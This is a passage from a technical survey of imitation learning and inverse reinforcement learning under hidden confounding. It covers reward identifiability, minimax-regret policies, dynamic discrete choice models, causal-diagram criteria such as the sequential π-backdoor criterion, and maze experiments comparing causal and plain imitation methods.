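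CAIL-T is therefore meant for tasks where trial and error is unacceptable, such as treating patients. An intermediate case is when recordings from the target environment exist but don't include expert actions. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) uses such recordings, together with ordinary demonstrations, to train an imitator that may stop partway through a task. Its guarantees hold under arbitrary changes in the dynamics. Stopping is a reasonable safeguard for a car that has not yet driven onto the bridge, but in medicine, stopping treatment is itself a treatment decision.

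## How much of the expert's reward function can be recovered

The guarantees for confounded rewards and confounded transitions both need a reward family specified in advance. Inverse reinforcement learning could in principle supply one by inferring the expert's goal from the demonstrations. But many different rewards explain the same behaviour, even when nothing is hidden. If the expert also acted on a hidden variable, the rewards that seem to explain the demonstrations can all be wrong.

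### Different rewards, same behaviour

Suppose for now that the imitator sees everything the expert saw and has enough demonstrations to know P(a|s) exactly. The reward function still can't be uniquely recovered, because some changes to it don't affect the expert's behaviour.

Potential shaping is the best-known example. It takes any function v of the state and adds γv(s′) − v(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. A cleaning robot might get a bonus for entering the kitchen, a small penalty for each step it stays there and a larger penalty for leaving. Over an episode the additions cancel, except for −v of the starting state. Every policy's return from that state changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

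Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe another change, S′-redistribution. If the reward depends on the next state, one can raise it for one outcome of an action and lower it for another, as long as the average for that state and action stays the same. They prove that shaping and redistribution together account for all the ambiguity when the expert is soft-optimal. Maximum-entropy methods assume this kind of expert, which takes every action with some probability but favours those with higher long-term value.

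For rewards that depend only on s and a, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a formula for every reward that fits a soft-optimal expert:

r(s,a) = λ log P(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s,a,s′) v(s′)

Here λ is the weight the expert puts on randomness, and the sum runs over next states. Each choice of v gives one reward function that fits the expert's action frequencies, and no other reward functions fit. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards, but the action frequencies supply only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves one free number per state.

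An exactly optimal expert reveals less. A reward then fits whenever some function v satisfies

r(s,a) ≤ v(s) − γ Σ T(s,a,s′) v(s′)

for all s and a, with equality for the actions the expert takes in the states it visits. The reward for any other action can be as low as one likes.

The set of all rewards that fit the expert's behavior is called the feasible reward set. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) credits the definition to Metelli and co-authors, who developed it in papers from 2021 and 2023. Their version required knowing the expert's action in every state, which recordings rarely show. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) points out that, without this knowledge, the only rewards certain to be feasible are those that make all actions optimal in every state where the expert's action is unknown.

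Ambiguity in the recovered reward matters when the environment changes, but not much if the imitator only wants to do well in the environment where the expert acted. Cao and colleagues show that a second expert with the same reward but a different discount factor or different transitions can reduce this ambiguity. If the two settings differ enough, the reward is determined up to a constant.

Confounded transitions amount to such a change. In the recordings from the windy bridge, neither steering action ever leads to the barrier, so a reward function that gives 1 per step on the road and 2 per step at the barrier explains the recordings as well as the true one. An imitator that planned with this reward under T would prefer to crash. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, when rewards depend on the next state, a reward that fits under one set of transitions can have any average value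 under another at every state and action where the two sets differ.

### An expert who only looks undecided

In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) describe doctors who always give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everybody else. A quarter of patients have low blood pressure, but the dataset doesn't record blood pressure. A standard method infers that B is the better treatment and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes, when none were.

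The inferred reward can also be flat. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of patient, which the doctor can tell apart and the records can't:

| | Reward for the first kind | Reward for the second kind | Average if everybody gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Treatment B | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The doctor gives A to the first kind and B to the second, which is optimal and earns 0.9 on average. In the records, the doctor seems to choose at random with equal probability. There is only one recorded state, so the formula of Cao and colleagues gives

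r(A) = r(B) = λ log ½ + (1 − γ)v

The maximum-entropy fit is therefore a constant, and its policy picks treatments at random. That policy earns 0.6, while always giving A would earn 0.8.

Checking the fitted model against the data wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the model predicts the doctor's choices perfectly. Adding records from a second doctor with a different discount factor wouldn't help either. If the treatments don't affect which patients come next, the second doctor would choose in the same way, and a flat reward would fit both sets of records.

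The fitted reward can rank the actions in the wrong order, because action frequencies show how often each action was best but not by how much. Suppose 60% of patients do slightly better on A (a reward of 0.6, against 0.5 on B) and the other 40% do far better on B (1, against 0 on A). The doctor gives A to 60% of patients, so the fitted reward for A is higher. But giving everyone A yields an average reward of 0.36, while giving everyone B yields 0.7.

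Hidden confounding poses a different problem from shaping. Without confounding, the feasible set is large but contains the true reward, whereas with confounding it can be small and exclude the true reward. If we assume that the doctor in the table was exactly optimal given the records, both treatments must be equally good, so only flat rewards are feasible. This rules out both the rewards that the imitator's own actions bring about (0.8 and 0.4) and the averages in the demonstrations (1 and 0.8).

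One repair is to let the expert look somewhat suboptimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does this for groups of imperfect demonstrators. Each demonstrator has a declared level ε, the maximum amount by which its return may fall short of the best possible return. A reward is feasible if every demonstrator's shortfall under it is within the declared level, so adding demonstrators can shrink the set of feasible rewards but never enlarge it.

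They measure the quality of the set by how suboptimal the truly best policy could look under some reward in it. They prove that this is at most

(total absolute difference between d and d*) + ε

where d* is the occupancy of the best policy, d is the occupancy of any weighted mixture of the demonstrators, and ε is the mixture's average declared level. (The occupancies are scaled to add up to 1.) A further theorem doesn't need anybody to be close to optimal. It requires instead that every badly wrong reward make some demonstrator look worse than its declared level, which rules that reward out.

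Kim and colleagues also construct datasets on which their own error bound is arbitrarily small, while a maximum-entropy fit stays wrong by a fixed amount. They attribute this to the tendency of likelihood methods to assign high rewards to whatever the demonstrators did often, good or bad. However, their bound is weaker than it looks in a large environment. They scale rewards to sum to 1 over all state-action pairs, so an error of 0.1 can be many times the average reward.

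When the expert has hidden information, ε is hard to choose. A policy that copies the doctor in the table falls 0.2 short of always giving A, so any ε below 0.2 excludes the true reward. The records don't contain this number. Even with ε set to exactly 0.2, the feasible set would include rewards under which A is better by 0.4 and rewards under which B is better by 0.4.

### Choosing a policy when many rewards are possible

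Most methods pick one feasible reward more or less arbitrarily and optimise it. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case loss instead:

min over π, max over r in the feasible set, of loss(r, π)

If the true reward is in the set, the imitator's actual loss can't exceed this value. The value is called the uninformativeness of the data, and it shows whether the demonstrations are good enough for the task.

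Maximising the worst-case return is no use if the set contains a reward that is zero everywhere, because every policy then has a worst-case return of 0 or less. Loss is usually defined as regret, the return of the best policy under r minus the return of π under r. The worst-case gap ν* from earlier sections compares π with the expert instead of the best policy.

Lazzati and Metelli illustrate regret with three actions and two possible rewards. Under the first reward, the first action earns 1 and the others 0. Under the second, the first action earns, say, 0.9, the second 1 and the third 0. Always taking the first action has a worst-case regret of 0.1. The best mixture takes the first action about 91% of the time and the second otherwise, for a worst-case regret of about 0.09. Lazzati and Metelli mistakenly suggest that mixing the two equally would also improve on always taking the first action,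 but the equal mixture has a regret of 0.5 under the first reward.

The same rule works for an expert with hidden information u, provided that the feasible set accounts for u. Suppose a one-step task has two actions and rewards between 0 and 1, and an expert who is optimal given u takes action 0 in 80% of cases and action 1 in 20%. Action 1 is then better in at most 20% of cases, and by at most 1 each time, so R for action 1 exceeds R for action 0 by at most 0.2. By the same argument, R for action 0 exceeds R for action 1 by at most 0.8.

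An imitator that takes action 0 with probability q has a regret of up to 0.8(1 − q) if action 0 is better and up to 0.2q if action 1 is better. The worst-case regret is smallest at q = 0.8, where both bounds equal 0.16. Copying the expert's frequencies gives q = 0.8 and is therefore the minimax-regret policy, which supports plain imitation more than its many failures elsewhere would suggest.

Minimizing the worst-case gap to the expert instead favors always taking action 0, the more common action. As with the biased coin, this policy can earn up to 0.2 less than the expert, while copying the expert's frequencies can earn up to 0.32 less. The imitator should therefore commit to the common action if it has to match the expert, but mix actions if the priority is to avoid missing a much better policy. The data don't determine which criterion to use, so whoever builds the imitator has to choose.

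The calculation becomes much harder over many steps. A companion paper, *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025), notes that finding the worst-case regret means maximising a convex function, for which no efficient general method exists. The rewards also need a limited range, since otherwise the worst-case regret is infinite for every policy.

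Rob-ReL, the algorithm in the robustness paper, solves a simpler problem: estimating how much better one given policy is than another. If the feasible rewards allow this difference to be anywhere from m to M, the midpoint has the smallest worst-case error, (M − m)/2. Lazzati and Metelli prove that Rob-ReL gets within any chosen distance of this optimum with a number of samples polynomial in the size of the task.

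In a demonstration of Rob-ReL, six pieces of feedback about a simulated road were consistent with any difference in performance between two policies from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL estimated the difference as 0.2, the midpoint of that range, and the true value was 0.39. An estimate based on an arbitrary feasible reward could have been off by as much as 1.64, twice the midpoint's maximum error. But the range includes zero, so the feedback didn't determine which policy was better.

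The centroid paper averages the regret over the feasible set instead of taking the worst case, which is equivalent to planning with the average reward. For an exactly optimal expert with one action per state, this average reward is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for the alternatives in each visited state. For a soft-optimal expert, it is log P(a|s), up to scale and a constant.

The average depends on which rewards count as equally likely. Lazzati and Metelli show that the obvious choice, all rewards between −1 and 1, favours some expert policies over others before any data arrive, and they construct a set that avoids this bias. If their model of the expert is right, planning with the average reward in the original environment gives a policy that is optimal for the true reward.

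A hidden variable violates that condition. For the doctor in the table, the average reward is log ½ for both treatments, so they are ranked equally, as they are in the maximum-entropy fit. For the doctor who gave A to 60% of patients, planning with log P(a|s) as the reward assigns everyone A, the worse treatment. Averaging and minimax are sensible ways to choose within a feasible set, but they can't correct for a set that excludes the true reward.

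### How much information might be missing

As in most work on inverse reinforcement learning, Benac and colleagues assume that the experts were near-optimal. But when the recorded decisions look inconsistent, they attribute this to incomplete records rather than to mistakes by the experts, and measure how much unrecorded information it would take to make the decisions optimal.

Their method, MP-IRL, runs in two phases:

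1. It fits an ordinary soft-optimal model, with one reward function for all episodes.
2. It freezes this reward and gives each episode n its own adjustment zₙ, which raises or lowers the reward of particular actions in particular regions of the recorded state. A penalty keeps the adjustments small and few.

The average size of z measures potential missingness. The adjustments don't reconstruct the hidden variable, and the method isn't meant to produce an imitator.

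In three simulated navigation tasks, the expert knew whether to turn left or right, but the learner saw only positions. The ordinary fit predicted nearly all moves correctly away from the junctions, but only 59% to 68% of moves at the junctions. The adjustments raised accuracy at the junctions to at least 97%. The size of z was 1.2 when one hidden bit controlled one turn, 1.1 when one bit controlled two turns, and 2.7 when two independent bits controlled two turns. This is good evidence that the size of z reflects the amount of hidden information and not just the number of decisions it affects.

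They also hid parts of the record in a cancer simulator and in real intensive care data on low blood pressure:

| Data | What the learner saw | Accuracy of the ordinary fit | Accuracy with adjustments | Size of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer simulator | All but one feature | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer simulator | Time and two tissue measurements | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Cancer simulator | Time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
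| Intensive care | All recorded features | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weakly predictive features | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

Within each dataset, z grows as useful features disappear and barely changes when features that predict little are added. A large z is therefore a reasonable sign that a developer should be wary of training an imitator on the records as they are.

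The accuracies deserve less weight because each zₙ is fitted to the same actions on which its accuracy is measured. The intensive care data has about 100,000 recorded steps from 1,684 stays, or roughly 60 per stay, while each stay has 120 adjustable numbers (30 regions times four actions). The penalty pushes most of these numbers towards zero, but 90% accuracy on the fitted actions doesn't mean that the model could predict a new patient's treatment.

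The adjustment z also does not separate missing information from mistakes, since a doctor who chose at random would need large adjustments to look optimal too. The 5.63 that remains with all recorded features could reflect what doctors noticed at the bedside, differences in habit between doctors, or plain error. Because zₙ is fixed for the whole episode, it suits a hidden context better than a variable that changes at every step.

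### What economists can identify from choices over time

Economists have worked on the same inverse problem for decades under the name dynamic discrete choice. In the standard model, which John Rust developed in the 1980s, the agent's reward for an action is R(s,a) plus a random shock. The agent sees the shock for each action before choosing, but the researcher never sees them. New shocks arrive at every step and don't affect the next state, so they are a hidden confounder that affects only the reward.

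The usual assumption is that the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, with mean zero and scale λ. The agent's choice frequencies are then exactly those of a soft-optimal expert. The average shock on the occasions when the agent chooses a works out as −λ log P(a|s), so

R̃(s,a) = R(s,a) − λ log P(a|s)

The gap is largest for rare actions because the agent takes a generally unattractive action only when that action's shock is unusually good. An imitator that copies the action frequencies without seeing the shocks loses expected reward equal to λ times the policy's entropy, or 0.69 per step when λ is 1 and the agent chooses between two actions with equal probability.

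So a maximum-entropy fit can work despite a hidden confounder if the confounder has exactly this form. The confounder in the earlier table doesn't, because A is better than B by 1 for half of the patients and worse by 0.2 for the rest.

Economists typically fix the free function v by assuming that γ is known and that one action, such as doing nothing, has a reward of zero in every state. With these assumptions, the formula of Cao and colleagues gives one linear equation per state, and the equations have exactly one solution for v. If the true reward for doing nothing varies between states, the inferred rewards will be wrong.

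Some hidden variables, such as a worker's ability or a patient's frailty, last longer than one step, so following the same agent over time helps. Suppose there are two hidden types, two actions and a single recorded state. The three unknowns are the share of one type and each type's probability of taking action 1. One period of data gives only one number, the overall frequency of action 1. With T periods, the relevant data are how many times each agent took action 1, and the distribution of this count gives T independent numbers. At least three periods are therefore necessary.

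Kasahara and Shimotsu (2009), in *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, prove that three periods can also be enough with more types. The recorded state must take at least as many values as there are types, the types must respond to it differently enough, and the transitions must not depend on the type. If choices also depend directly on the previous action, their result requires six periods and choice rules that do not change over time.

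Hu and Shum (2012), in *Nonparametric Identification of Dynamic Models with Unobserved State Variables*, let the hidden variable change from one period to the next. They need five periods of data, or four if the process follows the same rules throughout. But some of their other assumptions are stronger. The recorded data must vary enough with the hidden variable to distinguish its values, and the hidden variable's previous value must not directly affect the current state or action, which restricts how transitions can be confounded.

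*Conditional Choice Probability Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity* (Arcidiacono and Miller, 2011) gives a practical algorithm for estimating these models. The algorithm repeatedly estimates the probability that each agent is of each hidden type, given the agent's history, and then re-estimates the choice probabilities and rewards using those type probabilities as weights. The hidden type can be fixed or can change as a Markov chain.

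Given the choice probabilities and transitions for each value of u, and the same assumption about one action's reward, one can solve for R(s,a,u). Averaging this over P(u) gives the reward R that an imitator without access to u needs.

This approach works because u leaves a pattern in the expert's actions over time. If the coin in the XOR example kept its value for a whole episode, the expert would take the same action at every step, which an indifferent expert choosing at random would be very unlikely to do. But if u changes independently at each step and affects only the reward, the expert's other actions contain no information about it, and a longer recording only makes the estimate of P(a|s) more precise.

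## Using a causal diagram to choose which variables to match

CAIL-R and CAIL-T allow for every environment that fits the demonstrations, which is why their guarantees so often fail. Someone who knows how a task works can rule out many of those environments, and a causal diagram records this knowledge. It has a node for each variable, an arrow wherever one variable may directly influence another, and a two-headed arrow wherever two variables may share a hidden cause. It does not specify how strong an influence is or what form it takes. The information is in the missing arrows, because each one is a claim that some influence does not exist.

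An imitator can use a causal diagram to work out which recorded variables its policy should use. Sometimes it can also prove that copying the expert using those variables achieves the expert's return. The reward, written y in this section, has to appear in the diagram but doesn't have to be recorded.

### One action

For tasks with a single action, Zhang and colleagues give a test called the π-backdoor criterion. It applies to a set z of recorded variables that the action does not influence. The set is admissible if, after the arrows leaving the action are erased, it blocks every remaining path between the action and the reward.

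Including a variable in z usually blocks the paths that run through it. The exception is a collider, a variable at which two arrowheads on the path meet. A collider blocks the path unless z includes it or something it influences. The recorded traffic in the car-horn example was a collider between the horn and the wind.

If z is admissible, an imitator that copies P(a|z) achieves the expert's return. Given z, the expert's action is independent of the hidden influences on the reward, so R̃(z,a) = R(z,a). GAIL relies on this equality for the whole recorded state, but here it has to hold only for the chosen variables. Zhang and colleagues also prove that without an admissible set, no policy matches the expert in every environment consistent with the diagram.

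Their highway example shows how an extra input can make imitation worse. A driver watches the tail light of the car in front, which the drone footage does not show. The driver of a car to the left brakes in response to the same light. The weather, also unrecorded, affects both that braking and the reward. The front car's speed is an admissible set on its own, but adding the left car's braking makes the set inadmissible, because the braking is a collider between the tail light and the weather. In a simulation based on real traffic recordings, the imitator that used only the front car's speed reproduced the expert's distribution of rewards almost exactly, with a total absolute difference of 0.002. The difference was 0.29 for the imitator that also used the braking.

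Leaving variables out can be just as harmful. In *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim describe a driver who reacts to a sound that the imitator can't hear. The positions of the cars in front, behind and to the side determine the sound, so an imitator that sees all three can work out what the driver heard and earn the full reward of 1. If it can't see the car to the side, it earns 0.5 whatever it does.

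No choice of inputs helps in the coin example, where the hidden coin directly affects both the action and the reward. The criterion identifies tasks in which the imitator doesn't need the expert's private information, but it can't supply that information when the reward depends on it.

### Two actions

When the imitator takes several actions, it can sometimes make up for an early mistake. Suppose a road crew plans to block one of two lanes. A driver hears on the radio which lane will be free and sets the indicator for that lane (a₁). The indicator light comes on (w), the barrier comes into view (z), and the driver steers into the lane the light points to (a₂). The reward is 1 if the car avoids the barrier and 0 otherwise. The recordings contain everything except the crew's plan and the radio report.

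The diagram has a chain a₁ → w → a₂ → y and an arrow z → y. It also has a two-headed arrow between a₁ and z, because the hidden plan determines both.

The imitator doesn't hear the radio, so it can only set the indicator at random. Following the indicator light and steering away from the barrier both fit the recordings perfectly as steering rules. But an imitator that follows the light hits the barrier half the time, while one that steers away from the barrier never hits it.

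The sequential π-backdoor criterion of Kumor and colleagues distinguishes between these rules. It works as follows:

1. For each action, choose a set of variables recorded before it.
2. To check an action, redraw the diagram as if the imitator were already in charge of all later actions. This means erasing the arrows into each later action and drawing new ones from the variables chosen for it.
3. In the redrawn diagram, the action passes if its chosen set is admissible in the one-action sense, or if the action no longer has any influence on the reward.

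The steering passes with the barrier as its input, because z blocks the only remaining path, a₂ ← w ← a₁ ↔ z → y. It would also pass with the light or the indicator setting as its input, so checking the steering alone doesn't determine which input to use. No variable recorded before the indicator setting blocks the path a₁ ↔ z → y, so the indicator setting has no admissible set. It can pass only if the steering depends on the barrier alone, because the indicator then has no influence on the reward.

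If every action passes the test, an imitator that matches the expert's frequencies for each action, given the variables in that action's chosen set, achieves the expert's return. The proof works backwards from the last action. Letting the imitator choose that action leaves the distribution of rewards unchanged. In the resulting environment, the previous action is the last one the expert still controls, so the same argument applies to it, and so on back to the first action.

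Kumor and colleagues also prove that the criterion is necessary. If no choice of sets passes, imitation is impossible in some environment with the same diagram. No choice would pass if the barrier came into view only after the steering. The number of possible combinations grows exponentially, but their algorithm, FindOx, finds a valid combination in polynomial time if one exists.

Their criterion differs from the sequential backdoor criterion, which Pearl and Robins introduced in 1995 for estimating the effects of a series of treatments. The older criterion can hold even when no policy available to the imitator earns as much as the expert. Suppose u₁ and u₂ are hidden fair coins, each 0 or 1. The expert sets a₁ = u₁, then sees z = u₁ XOR u₂ and sets a₂ = z. The reward is 1 if a₁ XOR a₂ equals u₂, so the expert always earns it. The older criterion holds here, so one could calculate the effect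 of each pair of actions if the rewards were recorded. But an imitator can't see u₁, and z is independent of u₂, so it earns 0.5 on average whatever policy it follows.

Kumor and colleagues tested how much the choice of inputs matters by running behavioural cloning in 10,000 random environments for each of four diagrams. In the one diagram where a later action has to correct an earlier one, the average gap from the expert's return was 0.04% with the right inputs and 0.26% with all recorded variables. The wrong inputs therefore reduce the return very little in a typical random environment, and examples in which they halve it have to be constructed deliberately. Real tasks aren't random, so these results don't show how common large losses are in practice.

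### Why inverse reinforcement learning needs a minimal set

Cloning considers only one policy, the copy of the expert. Inverse reinforcement learning compares many policies, some of which behave quite differently from the expert, and must determine from the data what reward each would receive. Ruan and colleagues show that this may be impossible with a set of inputs that works for cloning.

Their example has two actions, a₁ and a₂, and two recorded variables, z₁ and z₂, that come before a₁ and a₂ respectively. The first action influences z₂. Hidden causes link z₁ to the reward, z₁ to z₂, and z₂ to a₂. The sequential criterion holds when a₁ depends on z₁ and a₂ depends on z₂. It also holds when a₁ depends on neither variable and a₂ depends on z₂. Only the second choice is minimal, meaning that removing any variable from it would violate the criterion.

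One environment of this kind shows what goes wrong with the larger choice. Let u, v and t be hidden fair coins. The expert picks a₁ at random, and then

z₁ = u XOR v,  z₂ = a₁ XOR v XOR t,  a₂ = t,  y = u

The reward is a coin flip that nobody can influence, so every policy earns 0.5 on average. In the demonstrations, however, the reward always equals z₁ XOR a₁ XOR z₂ XOR a₂. An imitator that trusts this pattern will set a₁ equal to z₁ and a₂ different from z₂, expecting to earn 1 every time. It would calculate a worst-case gap of −0.5, which appears to guarantee that it will beat the expert. But the pattern holds only while a₂ equals t, and that stops being true once the imitator chooses the actions. Leaving out z₁ prevents the mistake, because the average recorded reward is then 0.5 for every combination of a₁, z₂ and a₂.

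Theorem 1 of Ruan and colleagues guarantees that a minimal set avoids this problem. The imitator's occupancy over the chosen variables is then computable from the recordings. In this example it is

ρ_π(a₁,z₂,a₂) = π₁(a₁) · P(z₂|a₁) · π₂(a₂|z₂)

For a longer task, the product contains two factors for each action that influences the reward. The first is the recorded frequency of the action's chosen variables, given the earlier actions and their chosen variables. The second is the policy's probability for the action. The expert's occupancy ρ_E is how often each combination occurs in the recordings. Here both occupancies are probabilities for a whole episode instead of discounted counts.

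The return of any policy that uses these inputs is Σ R̃ ρ_π, where R̃ is the average reward in the demonstrations given the chosen variables and actions. The game from the opening section therefore applies to the occupancies ρ_π, with R̃ in place of R and the same guarantee when the worst-case gap ν* is 0 or less. If ν* is negative, the imitator is guaranteed to beat the expert, which cloning can do only without a guarantee.

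One can find a minimal set by starting from any set that satisfies the criterion and removing variables one at a time until removing any remaining variable would violate it. Bareinboim and colleagues note that this takes a polynomial number of steps.

### Causal GAIL

Allowing any reward function and adding Ho and Ermon's penalty turns the game into an adversarial one, as before:

min over π, max over D of { Σ ρ_E(a,z) log D(a,z) + Σ ρ_π(a,z) log(1 − D(a,z)) }

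Here a and z stand for all the relevant actions and chosen variables together. Ruan and colleagues call this method Causal GAIL. Its training loop is the same as GAIL's, except that the policy and the discriminator receive only the chosen variables. In the highway example, neither would receive the left car's braking.

In a version by Bareinboim and colleagues, the discriminator receives only the recorded outcomes that the unknown reward depends on, such as the distance to the car in front. Copying how often the expert takes each action given the chosen variables reproduces the distribution of these outcomes exactly, so a perfect match always exists, which was not true of CAIL-R.

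### The front-door case

Sometimes a hidden variable affects both the action and the reward, so that no admissible set exists, but the action affects the reward only through a recorded intermediate step. Suppose a doctor chooses a dose (a), the dose determines the level of a drug in the blood (z), and that level affects recovery (y). The doctor's unrecorded impression of the patient influences the dose and is related to recovery, but not to how the body absorbs the drug. Pearl's front-door formula covers this case, and Ruan and colleagues use it to compute the imitator's occupancy:

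ρ_π(a,z) = P(a) · Σ P(z|a′) π(a′), summed over a′

Here a′ is the dose the imitator gives and a is the dose the doctor would have given. The doctor's intended dose carries information about the hidden impression, and its distribution, P(a), stays the same when the imitator takes over. The imitator changes only the blood level. One could sample from this occupancy by pairing a blood level from the imitator's runs with a dose drawn at random from the demonstrations.

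With this pairing, a discriminator can detect a loss that plain GAIL would miss. An imitator that copies the doctor's dose frequencies produces the same pairs of dose and blood level as the doctor, so the two match perfectly under plain GAIL. In the front-door occupancy, the blood level is independent of the intended dose, but in the demonstrations they are statistically dependent. The two occupancies therefore differ whenever the doctor varies the dose and the dose affects the blood level.

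For the same reason, matching no longer guarantees success. The imitator has a guarantee only if ν* is 0 or less for its reward family, which depends on the specific numbers. Zhang and colleagues give an environment with front-door structure in which the expert sets a = u, z equals a, and the reward is 1 if z equals u. If u is a fair coin flip, the expert always earns 1 and every imitator earns 0.5 on average.

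A second environment has the same diagram but adds noise. Two hidden variables, u₁ and u₂, are each 1 with probability 0.9. The expert's action is u₁ XOR u₂, the intermediate step z equals the action but flips with probability 0.1, and the reward is 1 if z differs from u₂. The expert earns 0.82 on average. Copying the expert's action frequencies earns about 0.70, but always taking action 0 earns 0.82. Imitation is therefore possible here if one uses the actual frequencies as well as the diagram.

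To find such a policy without recorded rewards, Zhang and colleagues look for a surrogate, a recorded variable that carries all of the action's effect on the reward. If the front-door formula gives a policy's effect on the surrogate, the imitator can solve for a policy under which the surrogate has the same distribution as in the demonstrations. The reward then also has the same distribution as under the expert's policy.

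Ruan and colleagues prove a general rule that includes the front-door formula as a special case. If recorded rewards would make it possible to compute the return of every policy with a given set of inputs, then each return has the form Σ R̃ ρ_π, where the occupancy ρ_π depends only on the policy and the recordings. The same game then applies, and a second algorithm lists the sets of inputs for which this works.

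### The first experiments

Ruan and colleagues tested their approach on four small tasks:

- In a synthetic task with two actions, the diagram-based version of inverse reinforcement learning beat the expert, and diagram-based cloning equalled the expert. Standard cloning and standard inverse reinforcement learning fell short.
- The results were similar in a driving task that used speeds and accelerations from real highway recordings. The imitator also knew in which direction each variable affected the reward.
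- In a front-door task with images of handwritten digits as the intermediate step, the diagram-based method beat both kinds of cloning, and standard inverse reinforcement learning did worst.
- In an endless driving simulation, the diagram-based method equalled the expert by using the previous state and action as well as the current state.

The researchers wrote the diagrams that generated the data, so these results, which the paper shows as bar charts, confirm that the theory works when its assumptions hold. They also defined the reward, even in the task with real highway recordings. Where the method beat the expert, it had knowledge about the reward that cloning doesn't use, so part of its advantage comes from that knowledge and not from the treatment of hidden variables.

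### Long tasks and the sliding window

The causal diagram for a robot that takes a thousand steps per episode has thousands of nodes. The sets that FindOx returns also grow with every step, because the whole history may matter. Tagor and colleagues measured a computing time of over four hours for 2,000 steps.

Their remedy is to solve the problem for a short stretch of k + 1 steps and slide the solution along the episode. This takes a few seconds. They prove that the resulting sets satisfy the sequential criterion for the whole episode under two assumptions:

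- **Bounded influence.** Nothing more than k steps back matters directly to the current variables. This has to include chains of hidden common causes. Even if every arrow in a diagram spans a single step, such a chain can make it necessary to condition on an action two steps back.
- **The same structure at every step.** The diagram for one stretch of the episode looks like the diagram for any other.

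The physics simulators common in robotics research fit these assumptions fairly well, because a robot's next position depends on its current one and the forces acting at that moment. Tagor and colleagues acknowledge that a context that stays fixed throughout an episode violates the first assumption.

They combine the window with two algorithms that replace GAIL's discriminator. Causal SQIL gives a reward of 1 to every step in the demonstrations and 0 to every step the imitator takes, and trains on an equal mix of the two. Causal IQ-Learn learns the long-term value Q of each action directly from the demonstrations and the imitator's runs. The implied reward is Q minus the discounted value of the next state. Both algorithms can reuse old experience, which helps in a long maze, while GAIL needs fresh runs for every update.

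Tagor and colleagues tested eight algorithms on two simulated robots, each in a medium and a large maze. The ant is the robot with the unreliable compass described earlier. The humanoid has to cope with tremors in the ground, and has a vibration sensor in place of information about its own velocity. The success rates, in percent, were:

| | Ant, medium | Ant, large | Humanoid, medium | Humanoid, large |
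|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 87.6 | 55.9 | 33.8 | 7.0 |
| Causal IQ-Learn | 84.3 | 58.9 | 19.1 | 3.0 |
| Causal SQIL | 90.7 | 45.0 | 24.7 | 8.0 |
| Causal cloning | 77.9 | 39.8 | 10.4 | 8.0 |
| Causal GAIL | 74.1 | 7.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain cloning | 0 | 0 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| Plain GAIL | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Plain SQIL and plain IQ-Learn never exceeded 2.4%.

On the large ant maze, Causal IQ-Learn's lead over the expert is about the size of the statistical error, so it's safest to treat the two as equal. The large humanoid maze provides little evidence because the expert rarely succeeded and the imitators had only 100 attempts each. The earlier figure of about 90% for the two newer algorithms matches the result of adding up success rates over all four mazes, which gives the most weight to the easy ones. Averaging the four ratios instead gives 93% for Causal SQIL and 75% for Causal IQ-Learn.

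In the table, Causal GAIL failed in three of the four mazes even though it had the right inputs, so a correct diagram doesn't solve GAIL's difficulties with long tasks.

### What the maze tests measure

The researchers changed the distribution of the hidden wind and tremors after training. Before the change, plain GAIL, SQIL and IQ-Learn earned about as much reward as their causal versions, and sometimes more, because the extra sensor gave them useful information. Their rewards fell to near zero only after the change. The tests therefore show that leaving out the sensor protects an imitator when the hidden variable's distribution changes, but they provide little evidence that a diagram helps when the distribution stays the same.

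A further test varied how strongly the wind disturbed the compass. In the medium ant maze, the success rates in percent were:

| Strength of the disturbance | Causal GAIL | Plain GAIL | Causal IQ-Learn | Plain IQ-Learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 76.6 | 80.5 | 82.5 | 80.7 |
| 50% | 83.4 | 40.0 | 83.4 | 0 |
| 85% | 79.5 | 38.4 | 84.6 | 0 |
| 100% | 74.1 | 0 | 84.3 | 0 |

When the compass was nearly reliable, ignoring it helped little and may even have lowered GAIL's score by a few points. In the large maze, small errors add up over a longer route, and Causal SQIL reached 52% at the lowest setting while no plain method exceeded 21%. As the disturbance grew, plain GAIL's performance held up longer than plain IQ-Learn's. Tagor and colleagues suggest that GAIL recovers better because it learns from its own current runs, but it also had more practice than the other methods.

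A small example in their appendix allows an exact calculation. A robot chooses between a sheltered route, which succeeds 75% of the time, and an exposed one, which succeeds only when there is no wind. The wind blows a quarter of the time in the demonstrations, so the two routes are equally good. The expert takes whichever route it is facing, which is the sheltered one two-thirds of the time. The imitator can't see which way it is facing, but it has a compass that gives the wrong direction whenever the wind blows.

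| | Success with the original wind | Success when the wind blows 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.750 | 0.583 |
| Imitator that copies the expert's route frequencies and ignores the compass | 0.750 | 0.583 |
| Imitator that copies the expert's frequencies for each compass reading | 0.721 | 0.517 |
| Imitator that always follows the compass | 0.688 | 0.396 |

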